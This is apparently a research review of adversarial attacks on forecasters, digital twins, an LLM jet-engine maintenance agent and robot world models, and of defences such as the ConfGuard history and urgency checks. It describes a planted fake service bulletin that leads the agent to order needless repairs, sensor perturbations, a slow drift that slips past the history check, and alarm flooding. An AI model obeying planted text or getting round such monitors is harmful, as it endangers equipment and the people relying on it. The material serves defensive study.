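A simple forecaster might extend the latest trend by doubling the last reading and subtracting the one before it. Readings of 100 and 102 megawatts then give a forecast of 104. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 2 megawatts could raise them to 102 and 104, which makes the forecast 106, or 2 too high. If the attacker instead lowers the first to 98 and raises the second to 104, the forecast becomes 110. This error of 6 megawatts is three times as large, even though each reading changed by the same amount as before.

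For any forecaster that multiplies its readings by fixed weights and adds them up, the largest possible shift is the limit times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Here that is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. For small changes around a given input, a neural network often behaves roughly as if it had fixed weights of this kind. An attacker with full access to the network can calculate these weights, but one who can only send inputs and read the forecasts has to find them by trial.

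Most studies set a limit in advance on how much an attacker can change the data, for instance 10% of each reading. Anand and Pappas instead allow any change that doesn't set off an alarm, because they think real attackers have to worry more about detection than about the size of the change.

### Raising the error or choosing the forecast

Some attackers only try to make the forecast as wrong as possible, in whichever direction is easiest. Others try to produce a particular forecast, such as a low evening peak. An attacker who wants a harmful action approved usually needs to control the forecast in this second way, since an error in the wrong direction makes the check stricter.

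Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, tested attacks of this second kind on two forecasters, using six sets of weather, electricity and transformer data. The attacks aimed to push forecasts to 10% above the true values. The best attack reduced the average distance between forecast and target by 19 to 60%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, found that attackers could change the overall shape of a forecast, such as by scaling it or adding a drift, more easily than they could change a few chosen steps. Allowing larger changes to the input data helped only up to a point, after which the forecast could overshoot the target. These limits would make it harder for an attacker to lower only the forecast of tonight's peak.

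### How wrong the forecasts became

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied foundation models, which are large forecasters trained on many kinds of data so they can predict a new series without further training. They attacked six of these models on eight data sets from areas such as energy, weather, transport and sales. The table shows how much the attacks raised the average error, as a percentage of the normal error. Each range covers the eight data sets.

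| Model | Attacker with full access | Attacker who can only query the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 1,459 to 4,879% | 96 to 399% |
| TimeMoE | 4 to 81% | 37 to 160% |
| UniTS | 6 to 146% | −1 to 23% |
| Moirai | 31 to 163% | 6 to 72% |
| Chronos | Not tested | 5 to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 52 to 250% |

These averages include some fairly large changes to the data, which someone might notice. TimeMoE did worse against the attacker who knew less than against the one with full access. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its design disrupts the calculation the full-access attack depends on. If so, its low figures in the first column are poor evidence of robustness. UniTS held up best against queries, perhaps because its developers trained it on several tasks.

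The most recent readings usually had the most influence on the forecast. The evidence on longer input windows is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that making the window four times as long increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) found in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that attacks weakened as the window grew. The two studies used different models and different rules for what the attacker could change.

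Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, tried to do more damage with fewer changes. Their attacker has full access to the forecaster but only to recent data, and attacks at fewer than 10% of time steps. On two sets of household electricity data, the error at the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times as large as under an earlier attack that altered about as many steps without selecting them. This figure compares the two attacks, not the new attack with the forecaster's normal error, although the abstract presents it as a 2.42-fold increase in prediction error.

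INTARG also attacks when the forecaster gives a wide range of likely values. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign of confidence, although it normally indicates uncertainty. Part of the extra error may therefore come from moments that were hard to forecast anyway.

Anand and Pappas describe an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. On three data sets, covering traffic, river flow and births, it caused 1.4 to 3.8 times as much error as their full-access attack. The difference is probably due to the weakness of the full-access attack, which stopped searching at the first alarm and barely affected the births forecast. The attacker does need the alarm threshold and the true values that the forecaster is trying to predict, and in practice would have to estimate those values.

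### Digital twins of a water network and a heat exchanger

In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) attacked the forecaster in a digital twin of a Spanish water supply network. The forecaster predicts water consumption from past daily use and temperature, and the attacker had full access to the model. Changes of up to 1% of each input's range raised the average error from 24% to 33% in one version of the model and from 25% to 36% in another. A check that relied on this forecaster would need a wide safety margin even without an attacker, because the forecasts are normally off by about a quarter.

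Homaei and colleagues also varied the size of the changes over time to make the attack harder to notice. Their evidence that this worked consists of plotted curves rather than a test against a detector.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied four neural networks that could serve in the digital twin of a nuclear plant. The networks use 102 inputs, such as the inlet temperature and the heating along a channel, to calculate the pressure and flow at 3,977 points in a simulated heat exchanger, rather than to forecast a time series. Their normal error was about 1.5%. The attacker could only query the networks but knew the plausible range of each sensor.

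Changing a single input pushed the error above 10% in at least 87% of cases for every network. Random changes of the same size almost never did, so a network that handles sensor noise well may still be easy to attack. A standard test for unusual values did not detect any of the successful single-input attacks. In *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks*, Spirito, Zhang and Hossain (2023) simulated an attack that alters the training settings of a nuclear plant's digital twin rather than its data.

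### Changes that contradict each other

Su and colleagues object that many published attacks on forecasters couldn't happen as tested, because a forecaster's input windows overlap. With a window of 96 readings, each reading appears in 96 successive windows. Earlier attacks calculate the best changes for each window separately, so they may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. But a meter normally reports each reading once, and that value then becomes part of the record.

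Suppose the trend forecaster's true readings are 100, 102 and 104. To make the first forecast 6 too high, the attacker must report the 102 as 104, but to make the next forecast 6 too high, the attacker must report it as 100. An attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can therefore only raise all the readings by 2, which makes each forecast 2 too high instead of 6.

Su and colleagues therefore required each reading to have the same change in every window. They chose each change by its combined effect on all the windows that contain the reading, and limited it to 10% of the reading's value. On road traffic data, attacks that could change the same reading differently in different windows raised the squared error of one forecaster, TimesNet, by up to 105%, while the consistent attack raised it by 15%.

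Across four forecasters, the consistent attack raised the squared error by an average of 10% on traffic data, 11% on transformer data and 26% on electricity data. When the attacker worked out the changes on one forecaster and used them against another, the average increases were only 2 to 8%. Meeting the objection therefore greatly reduces the measured damage but does not eliminate it.

Under the same rule, they did more damage than the earlier attacks, some of which made the traffic forecasts slightly more accurate. But Su and colleagues made the earlier attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading, which is unlikely to be the best an attacker could do.

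The consistent attack isn't fully realistic either, because it chooses the change to a reading using later windows, which contain readings that don't exist yet when the meter reports. INTARG works with data as they arrive, but the objection about overlapping windows seems to apply to it. INTARG leaves the input clean between attacks, even when that input should contain a reading it has just altered.

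The objection is weaker against an attacker who needs only one wrong forecast. They can tailor all the changes to the window that matters and ignore the effect on other windows, although they still have to make most of the changes before seeing the later readings. An attacker who controls the forecaster's input can also make contradictory changes, because they can rewrite the whole window each time. An operator could detect this with little effort by comparing successive windows, whose overlapping parts should be identical.

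### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs paired with the correct answers. In image recognition this often makes the model less accurate on ordinary data. Anand and Pappas found this loss of accuracy on only one of three data sets. The table shows the average error before and after the extra training, in each data set's own units.

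| Data | Normal error, before | Normal error, after | Error under attack, before | Error under attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

On the traffic data, the training raised the normal error by about 6% and lowered the error under attack by about 5%. The river forecasts improved both with and without the attack, but the attack added 1.44 to the error before the training and 2.75 after it. The training seems to have made that forecaster more accurate without making it more resistant. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect even before the training.

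*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain for a network that classifies time series instead of forecasting them. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack by 4.7 to 18.6% and its normal accuracy by 0.4%. The original training data were sparse, so the altered examples may have helped simply by adding more data.

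An alarm also limits the attacker. Anand and Pappas compared two detectors for their electricity forecaster, a learned one and a simple one that measures the size of the forecast error. After adversarial training, an attack that avoided the learned detector raised the error from 46 to 225, and one that avoided the simple detector raised it to 108. Anand and Pappas favour the learned detector because the attacker got less error for each unit of change. But the simple detector does better on the measure that Urbina and colleagues proposed for industrial plants, which counts the harm an undetected attacker can do and the number of false alarms. The simple detector gave two or three false alarms a year, while the learned one gave four or five a month.

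Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, argue that adversarial training takes a lot of computation for large forecasters and can fit known attacks too closely. They leave the forecaster unchanged and inspect its input. Six small learned models each examine a different kind of evidence, and a seventh decides whether to accept the window of readings. Discarding a rejected window would interrupt the forecasts, so the system smooths its readings instead, using a similar clean window from the same customer as a guide.

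The detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was above 0.91 out of 1 in every test across three energy data sets and two existing attack methods. The repair reduced the squared error between the altered readings and the true ones by up to 83%. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16-millisecond limit that Shi and colleagues adopted from an industry standard.

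The detector learned from labelled examples of attacks, and *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) warns that many such detectors are vulnerable to attacks that weren't in their training data. They can also flag real changes as attacks. For example, a heatwave can raise demand well above its usual level, and smoothing out that rise would make the forecast wrong even without an attacker.

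An independent physical check doesn't need examples of attacks. *BALLAST* (2026) pairs a learned twin of an industrial plant with a monitor that tests whether the flows in and out balance. If the twin and the sensors agree but the flows don't balance, somebody has probably manipulated the sensor data. If the twin and the sensors disagree but the flows balance, the twin is probably wrong. The monitor cut the success rate of attacks that corrupted 10% of the twin's data from 78.5% to 12.1%. The defence doesn't cover an attacker who knows the physics and falsifies the readings and command logs together.

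### From a wrong forecast to a wrong decision

Nearly all these results measure how wrong a forecast becomes. As in the water tank example, the result of an approval check changes only if the error moves the prediction across the limit.

Suppose the buses would add 10 megawatts to a line that can carry 100. The check then approves charging if the forecast for everyone else is 90 or less. If the forecast is 93, an attacker has to lower it by at least 3 to get a false approval. An attack that moves the forecast from 80 to 84 makes it less accurate but doesn't change the decision.

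Percentages of squared error are hard to compare with such a margin. Suppose the forecaster is typically off by 4 megawatts, so its squared error is 16. If the attacker's shift is unrelated to the ordinary errors, the two squares add up:

squared error under attack ≈ 4² + shift²

A rise of 15%, such as the one from the consistent attack on TimesNet, then corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.5 megawatts, which is too small to get the buses approved. A rise of 105% corresponds to about 4.1 megawatts, which is enough if the shift is downwards. Whether an attack matters can therefore depend on the realism objection. An attacker who prepares for a single evening might cause a larger shift than 1.5 megawatts, because the 15% figure comes from attacking every window at once.

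Roy and colleagues' results also depend heavily on how much error counts as success. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack exceeded each error level, as a range across the four networks.

| Error above | One input altered | Three inputs altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87 to 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 52 to 71% | 67 to 100% |
| 30% | 9 to 25% | 13 to 95% |
| 40% | 0% | 0 to 78% |

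The paper's abstract reports errors of 37 to 63% from changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs. One input out of 102 is just under 1%, but no single-input attack in the table caused an error above 40%, so the largest errors apparently required changing more inputs. An average over the whole heat exchanger can also hide large errors at individual points. In one attack that altered three inputs, the error at some points was larger than the normal range of values there, and a safety limit may apply at such a point.

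These studies mostly average over many windows, but an attacker who can choose when to act needs only one evening when the forecast is already close to the limit. How often that happens depends on the plant and the margin its operators keep, so a forecasting benchmark can't measure it. That requires a test that includes the decision. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), no earlier study had followed an altered prediction of a machine's remaining life through an AI agent to the maintenance decision.

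## A maintenance agent that relies on predicted remaining life

The paper *ConfGuard* proposes a check of the same name for an AI agent that schedules maintenance on jet engines. A neural network predicts an engine's remaining life from its sensor readings. Remaining life is the number of operating cycles, such as flights, left before the engine fails. A language model then looks up the relevant procedure in a collection of manuals and writes a work order. ConfGuard tests the prediction before the language model receives it and the work order before it takes effect.

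Such agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *PHMForge* (April 2026), Li, Feng and colleagues gave agents 99 maintenance tasks. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 80.8% of them. Most failures came from calling the right tools in the wrong order.

### How an attacker reaches the agent

The attacker may want to prevent a repair that an engine needs or trigger one that it doesn't. If the predicted remaining life is falsely high, the check may both wrongly approve a decision to keep flying and wrongly block an order for the repair.

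An attacker can plant text in a manual that the agent retrieves. In *ConfGuard*'s example, a fake service bulletin tells the agent to schedule an immediate replacement. The agent may obey while still reporting the remaining life correctly, so checking only the reported number would not stop the order.

An attacker can also alter the sensor window, which holds the readings from the last 30 cycles. Many attacks on forecasters calculate new changes for each window. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a single set of small changes that works on most windows. An attacker can calculate it in advance, without seeing the live readings. Under this attack, two networks predicted a remaining life more than 10% too high for 81 to 87% of the samples, compared with 21 to 28% without it. Changes calculated for one network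 worked about as well on the other.

An attacker still has to get the changes into the data. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) suggests that a person with access to an aircraft could do this by attaching a device to the network that carries its sensor readings.

In *ConfGuard*, the sensor attack mostly lowers the predictions of remaining life. It searches for the largest error in either direction, and this neural network's predictions are easier to lower than to raise. The researchers could typically lower a prediction by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. The experiments therefore test the defense more severely against attacks that cause needless repairs than against attacks that suppress needed ones.

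### Comparing a prediction with the engine's history

Wear doesn't normally reverse itself. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review, describes how developers can build this into a model of crack growth or battery decline by penalising any recovery in its measure of health. ConfGuard applies the same idea to a model's predictions, without changing the model. Under its rule, predicted remaining life can never rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The predictions have a cap of 125 cycles, so a healthy engine may stay at 125 for a while.

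The history check has four steps:

1. It takes the last 30 predictions that it accepted for the engine.
2. From each one, it subtracts the number of cycles the engine has run since. When it tests for a rise, it skips this subtraction for predictions near the cap.
3. The median of the results is the remaining life to expect now.
4. If the new prediction differs from this by more than a tolerance, the case goes to a person and the language model never receives it. Otherwise, the new prediction joins the history.

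For these engines the tolerance is about 20 cycles. Suppose an engine's earlier predictions agree with each other and the last one, a cycle ago, was 20, so the next should be 19. If an attacker alters the sensor window and the network predicts 60, the check rejects the prediction because it is 41 cycles too high. A fixed range of 0 to 125 would accept it, because many healthy engines have 60 cycles left. The table gives three more cases.

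| Last prediction | New prediction | Expected | Difference | Fixed range | History check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 19 | 41 too high | Accepts | Rejects |
| 20 | 35 | 19 | 16 too high | Accepts | Accepts |
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 59 too low | Accepts | Rejects |
| 100 | 85 | 99 | 14 too low | Accepts | Accepts |

The check needs a tolerance because predictions are noisy even when wear is steady. *LAST-RAG* (2026) notes that a health measure based on vibration or sound can rise and fall with the machine's load while the damage keeps getting worse.

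The physical rule also has exceptions. Li and colleagues name capacity regeneration, in which a battery regains some of its lost capacity, as the main source of error in their battery forecasts. Repairs also raise an engine's remaining life, so the operator would have to restart the history after each one. Sudden damage can lower the best estimate by far more than one cycle, and the check would then send the case to a person, which is probably right.

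### What the false-alarm bound promises

ConfGuard sets its tolerance by conformal calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes conformal prediction as a way to put error bounds on a model's predictions without assuming anything about the model. The bounds are based on the model's errors on cases with known answers, because errors on new cases of the same kind should be about the same size.

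The simplest use is to put a range around a prediction. Suppose an engineer has 99 such cases, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the 90th as the margin on each side of a new prediction. The resulting range contains the true value at least 90% of the time. ConfGuard's margin is about 28 cycles, so a prediction of 70 cycles gives a range of 42 to 98. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022), which used the same family of engine data, notes that a more accurate model gives narrower ranges.

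Under attack the 90% no longer holds, because altered readings don't resemble the calibration cases. ConfGuard therefore uses calibration for a promise about engines that nobody is attacking. The operator chooses what share of such an engine's windows the check may wrongly send to a person, for example 5%. A theorem by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, then gives the tolerance. The operator runs the check over the complete records of some unattacked engines, tries a series of tolerances, and keeps the smallest one that satisfies

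(sum of the engines' false-alarm shares + 1) / (number of engines + 1) ≤ 5%

The added 1 in the numerator stands for the next engine in the worst case, where all its windows cause false alarms. With 50 engines, the shares can add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1% per engine. With fewer than 19 engines, the added 1 alone puts the result above 5%, so no tolerance qualifies.

The method calibrates on complete records because one false alarm can lead to others. A rejected prediction doesn't join the history, so the check compares the next windows with older and older predictions. When the researchers calibrated on separate windows instead, a version of the check that used only five past predictions sent 14.0% of unattacked windows to a person, almost three times the target.

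The limit on false alarms is an average over engines, so a single engine may cause many more. It also assumes that the new engines resemble those used for calibration. *CORA* (2026) applies the same mathematics to limit how often agents that operate a phone take a harmful action. That limit also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, so it is unreliable against an attacker. A limit on false alarms is less affected because it only has to hold in ordinary operation.

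### Comparing the agent's decision with a fixed policy

The urgency check deals with planted text. Every work order has one of three urgencies: maintain now, inspect, or no action. Ordinary program code derives the urgency separately from the range around the prediction. It requires maintenance now if the range extends below 25 cycles, no action if the whole range is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. (The formula printed in *ConfGuard* requires the top of the range to be below 25, but a range this wide could never meet that condition, and the reported results fit the bottom of the range.)

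If the agent's urgency differs from the policy's, the system rejects the order and gives the agent one more try. After a second mismatch, the case goes to a person. In the fake bulletin example, the prediction is 70, with a range of 42 to 98, so the policy requires an inspection and the system rejects the order for immediate replacement.

Planted text can't change the range, because the neural network takes only sensor readings as input. But the urgency check doesn't protect against altered readings, since the agent and the policy would both rely on the same false prediction.

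### How far an attacker can get with one altered window

The main results use NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025). Each simulated engine starts out normal and then develops a fault that grows until the engine fails, so the data suits a check based on irreversible wear.

The researchers examined all 10,196 windows from 100 test engines. For each window, they calculated the highest and lowest predictions that the check would accept, up to 65 cycles from the network's original prediction. They worked out whether either would lead to a harmful decision. The table shows the share of windows in which an attacker could cause a harmful decision without triggering an alarm. It counts engines with more than 60 cycles left as healthy and those with fewer than 25 as failing.

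| Check | Unattacked windows sent to a person | Healthy engines: needless maintenance | Failing engines: no action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| History of 5 predictions | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| History of 10 predictions | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| History of 30 predictions | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0% |

The protection depends on how good the predictions are. In another simulation, the engines' predicted life stayed at the cap until a fault suddenly showed. The check still kept its false alarms below 5% on average, but an undetected attacker could trigger needless maintenance in 65.9% of healthy windows. The false-alarm bound holds even for a poor predictor, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the check stops attacks.

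Rival defences did well until the attacker adapted to them. This table gives the share of healthy windows in which the attack led to needless maintenance.

| Defence | Unattacked windows sent to a person | Fixed sensor attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Escalating uncertain predictions | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
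| Detector for unusual readings | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| History check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector for unusual readings did slightly better than the history check against the fixed attack, but it failed against the adapted attack because readings that look ordinary can still make the network predict wrongly. The history check applies its limit to the prediction itself, so an operator can calculate in advance how far one undetected attack can move it.

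### A slow drift through the history check

An attacker who alters many windows in a row can shift the predictions much further, because each false prediction that passes joins the history and lets the next one go a little further. False satellite fixes can gradually shift a vehicle's position estimate in the same way. Once the attacker's predictions dominate the history, each new one can be about 21 cycles lower than the last. *ConfGuard* estimates that a healthy engine at the cap could then be falsely ordered in for maintenance in as few as four windows.

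In this test, the attacker triggered needless maintenance in 63.8% of healthy windows despite the history check, compared with 100% under the fixed range. The attacker also suppressed maintenance undetected at a rate of 22.1%, whether the agent used the history check, the fixed range or no check. The abstract's figure of zero for suppression applies only to attacks that alter a single window. The drift figures of 63.8% and 22.1% are upper limits, because the test let the attacker choose any prediction that small sensor changes could produce.

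The comparison with the rival defences also covers only single windows. The detector for unusual readings keeps no history, so an attacker could presumably repeat the 50.4% result in successive windows. The history check may have little or no advantage against a patient attacker.

An obvious remedy is to compare predictions with the engine's state at its last inspection instead of with recent predictions. When the researchers updated the reference only every 25 cycles, the 63.8% fell to 48.0%. With updates every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because by then the reference no longer matched the engine. A stricter tolerance helped only modestly. With a history of five predictions, raising the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 20% lowered the patient attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%.

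### Results with a language model in the loop

The researchers then ran Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight language model, with the checks in place and gave it 300 queries for each kind of attack. The table shows how often each attack put the wrong urgency into a work order. The sensor attack was the fixed, non-adaptive version. "Instructions only" means a defensive prompt that also states the maintenance policy, and the other rows add checks to that prompt. The provenance monitor tracks where the values in a work order came from and blocks those taken from retrieved text.

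| Defence | Unattacked decisions sent to a person | Planted text | Altered sensors | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | Not applicable | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| Provenance monitor | 0% | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| History check | 8% | 26% | 8% | 9% |
| Urgency check | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Both ConfGuard checks | 8% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The urgency check on its own made the sensor attack more successful. Under the policy, the altered readings required immediate maintenance in all 300 cases, but in 102 of them the agent had cautiously ordered an inspection. The agent's unreliability in following the policy had accidentally given some protection against the attack. The check, which relied on the false readings, rejected those inspections because they didn't match the policy, and the agent ordered the needless maintenance on its second try.

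The second try can also raise costs when an engine is failing. In the few cases where an attacker raised the predicted remaining life without triggering an alarm, the agent's second answer was to do nothing. *ConfGuard* puts the average cost of a decision under this attack at $840 with the second try and $205 without it. But dropping the second try would send 46% of unattacked decisions to a person, because Qwen3-14B ignored the stated policy in 41% of them. Four other small models ignored it in 46 to 65%. A stronger agent might need fewer corrections, but the researchers tested no frontier model.

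The 0% success rate for planted text is true by definition. An attack counts as successful if it makes the order's urgency differ from the policy's, and the check rejects exactly those orders. In effect, the policy sets the urgency and the agent fills in the rest of the form. *ConfGuard* argues that the agent is still useful because somebody has to find the procedure, choose the parts and assign a technician.

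A test of this kind can also make a bad agent look safe. Without the policy in its instructions, Qwen3-14B ordered an overhaul for all 300 unattacked queries. The scoring didn't count overhauls as harmful, so the sensor attack had a success rate of 0%.

### Weaker results on a real compressor

The researchers repeated the one-window calculation on a harder set of simulated engines, with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, and on readings from a real air compressor on the Porto metro.

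| Data | Unattacked windows sent to a person | Needless maintenance, fixed range | Needless maintenance, history check | Suppression, fixed range | Suppression, history check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder simulated engines | 3.0% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Real compressor | 7.5% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

The compressor's record contains only two failures, far fewer than the 19 records the false-alarm bound requires, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% target. The tolerance was 2.5 days of remaining life, more than the 2 days at which the policy orders immediate maintenance. Operators with one machine and few past failures, who must be common, couldn't calibrate the check properly.

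### Fields the check doesn't cover

Planted text can change the part number, the technician's qualification or the date without changing the urgency. These attacks succeeded 16% of the time with both ConfGuard checks and 18% with instructions alone. Adding the provenance monitor reduced the success rate to zero, but the combined system sent 24% of those queries to a person.

*ConfGuard* prioritizes the urgency field because it assumes that a missed failure costs $50,000, while an error in another field costs $100 to $2,000 and can be corrected at the next visit. The assumption about other fields seems optimistic for an aircraft, where a mechanic might install a wrong part that then fails in flight.

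### Forcing every decision to a person

An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. The researchers tuned a sensor attack to make the predictions look as implausible as possible, and the history check sent 96.1% of queries to a person. The agent issued no wrong orders but did almost no work. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated the same kind of attack on language models' safety filters, triggering false alarms to block legitimate requests.

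*ConfGuard* assumes that a maintenance planner needs half an hour for each case. For a fleet with 100 decisions a day, the attack would create 48 hours of work a day, compared with 4 hours at the 8% rate in the agent test. Real warnings would wait in the same queue. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the British safety regulator HSE cites the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion and fires. Overloaded planners might approve cases without looking closely, or turn the check off.

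This attack is at least easy to notice. Calibration shows how many false alarms a fleet normally produces, so a sudden rise across many engines suggests tampering. The researchers propose an alarm based on that rate and a limit on escalations per engine, but they tested neither. Someone would also have to decide what happens once an engine reaches its limit, because letting the agent's orders through would let the attacker bypass the check.

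### Tampering with the check itself

All these results assume that the attacker can't change the neural network, the calibration data, the policy or the checking program. *ConfGuard* recommends keeping them on the plant's control side, away from the agent's software container. If an attacker could raise the tolerance from 20 cycles to 50, the jump from 20 to 60 would pass the check.

A change to the neural network could be harder to find. The history check tests whether an engine's predictions are consistent with each other, so it misses an error that has been there from the start. Suppose somebody altered the network before the engine entered service so that it added 30 cycles to every prediction below the cap. The predictions would still fall by one each cycle, so the check would accept them until the engine failed with a predicted life of about 30 more cycles.

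## Altered camera images and a robot's predicted future

The maintenance agent's neural network predicted a single number, which ConfGuard could compare with the engine's history. Some robots predict what their cameras will show next, and there may be no history to compare that with, because the robot has never made the same movement in the same place. If an attacker alters the camera image, the robot bases its prediction on a false picture. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (June 2026), Chen, Ji and Guo argue that this mainly endangers systems that treat the prediction as fact, but their experiments support only part of that claim.

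### Robots that predict before they act

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes world models, which only predict, from world action models. A world action model controls the robot, producing both its movements and a prediction of what the camera will see. In a common design called imagine-then-execute, a video model first generates pictures of the next stages of the task, and another model then works out movements that would lead to those stages. Errors in the generated pictures can carry over into the movements.

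An approval check needs the opposite order, with the movement first and then the prediction. Some models can work in both orders. The gate in *WAtcher*, for example, gets its predicted camera views from the robot's own video model.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, and an altered image shifts the cup's predicted position by 5 centimetres. A controller that takes a new image after every few movements starts in the wrong direction, but it can correct itself if the new image is genuine. A planner that compares the predicted results of several movements picks the one that suits the false position. A safety gate may approve a movement that knocks the cup over, and the next image comes too late to prevent it.

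### A controller that held up and a planner that failed

Chen and colleagues tested three systems in simulation on ten long tabletop tasks. Their attacker had full knowledge of the robot's models and could make small changes to the camera image, but couldn't alter the models.

The controller LingBot-VA uses its prediction when choosing a movement, then keeps taking new images. Spoiling its prediction lowered its success rate only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.966, with each rate measured over at least 143 runs. Another controller, RynnVLA-002, doesn't use its prediction to choose movements. A disturbance designed to spoil that prediction left its success rate at 100%, while one aimed directly at its movements reduced it to zero.

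The third system, LaDi-WM, uses predictions to refine its movements. Chen and colleagues built a planner on top of it. Every five steps, the planner predicted the results of four candidate movements and chose the one with the best score. The table shows the planner's success rate on one task, with 20 runs for each figure. The rate was 0.55 with unaltered images.

| Size of the change to the image | Random noise | Attack |
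| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Largest | 0.40 | 0 |

Random noise can't really have improved the planner, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.70 is probably chance. The gap between 0.70 and 0.05 is far too large to be chance. At the two smaller sizes, the planner failed because the changes were chosen to harm it, not because the image was slightly worse.

The contrast with the controller is less well supported. Wang and colleagues point out that the two results come from different systems and different kinds of access, since the attack on LingBot-VA corrupted the predicted future directly while the attack on LaDi-WM altered the camera image. The planner also took a new image every five steps, so it had the same opportunity to correct itself as a controller, but the new images were false too.

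The controller may also have faced a weak attack. When Chen and colleagues altered its camera images directly, it still succeeded in 94.3% of runs. In another test, a fixed disturbance was a poor attack on the controller, whatever its effect on the prediction, because it did less harm than random noise of the same size. The controller's success rate stayed between 83% and 100% with the disturbance but fell to zero with the noise.

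### Whether the false prediction caused the failures

To find out which part of the planner the false images had harmed, Chen and colleagues gave false images to one part at a time, again with 20 runs each and the largest change.

| Images used to score the candidates | Images used to produce the final movement | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | Genuine | 0.55 |
| False | False | 0 |
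| False | Genuine | 0.60 |
| Genuine | False | 0 |

The success rate in the third row was 0.60, no worse than normal. It should have been lower if the planner had failed because it chose movements by false predictions. The harm came from the last step, in which LaDi-WM produces the movement. That step uses the camera image directly, along with a prediction made from it. Both depend on the same encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, so the test can't separate their effects, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that the prediction caused the harm is therefore weak, but the paper's abstract still presents the result as the failure of an "imagination-driven" planner.

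The test doesn't show that planners are safe from false predictions either. The planner in this test had only four candidate movements, and if all four were reasonable, it would have picked a reasonable one even with completely scrambled scores. At the largest image change, random noise alone did some damage, so the result may not hold for smaller changes, where the difference between noise and attack was clearest.

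*TRAP* (2026) describes an attack designed specifically to disturb a planner's ranking of predicted futures, and the attack worked on two other world models. But Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to this result. The attack also changes the image that other parts of the system use, so the robot's failure doesn't prove that the disturbed ranking caused it.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether a spoiled prediction would mislead a program that checks it. One verifier judged the prediction untrustworthy in every attacked case. They accept that this result is partly true by construction, because the verifier measured how far the prediction had moved from the original, and the attack was built to increase that distance. An independent verifier, which named the robot's task from the predicted future, was wrong in only 12% of attacked cases. That is a single case if the test used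 eight, as the steering test reported alongside it did.

### New images don't help if they are all false

Controllers that keep taking new images can fail completely. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, put a small patch in a fixed part of the camera image and left it there throughout each run, so new images did not correct the errors it caused. A controller called FastWAM normally succeeded in 97.65% of runs across 40 simulated tasks. It never succeeded with the patch, but succeeded in 81.45% of runs with a random patch of the same size. The original patch also reduced the success rates of two versions of another controller, DreamWAM, to 1.45% and 1.00%, although Lu and colleagues had not adjusted it for them.

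FastWAM doesn't generate a prediction of the future while it runs, so this attack can't have worked by falsifying one. Its developers suggest in *Fast-WAM* (2026) that learning to predict video may help a robot mainly during training. Lu and colleagues trace the failure to the image encoder, where the patch changed the numbers describing the whole scene, not just the part it covered. LaDi-WM's two routes also share an encoder, so the encoder is a plausible cause of LaDi-WM's failure too.

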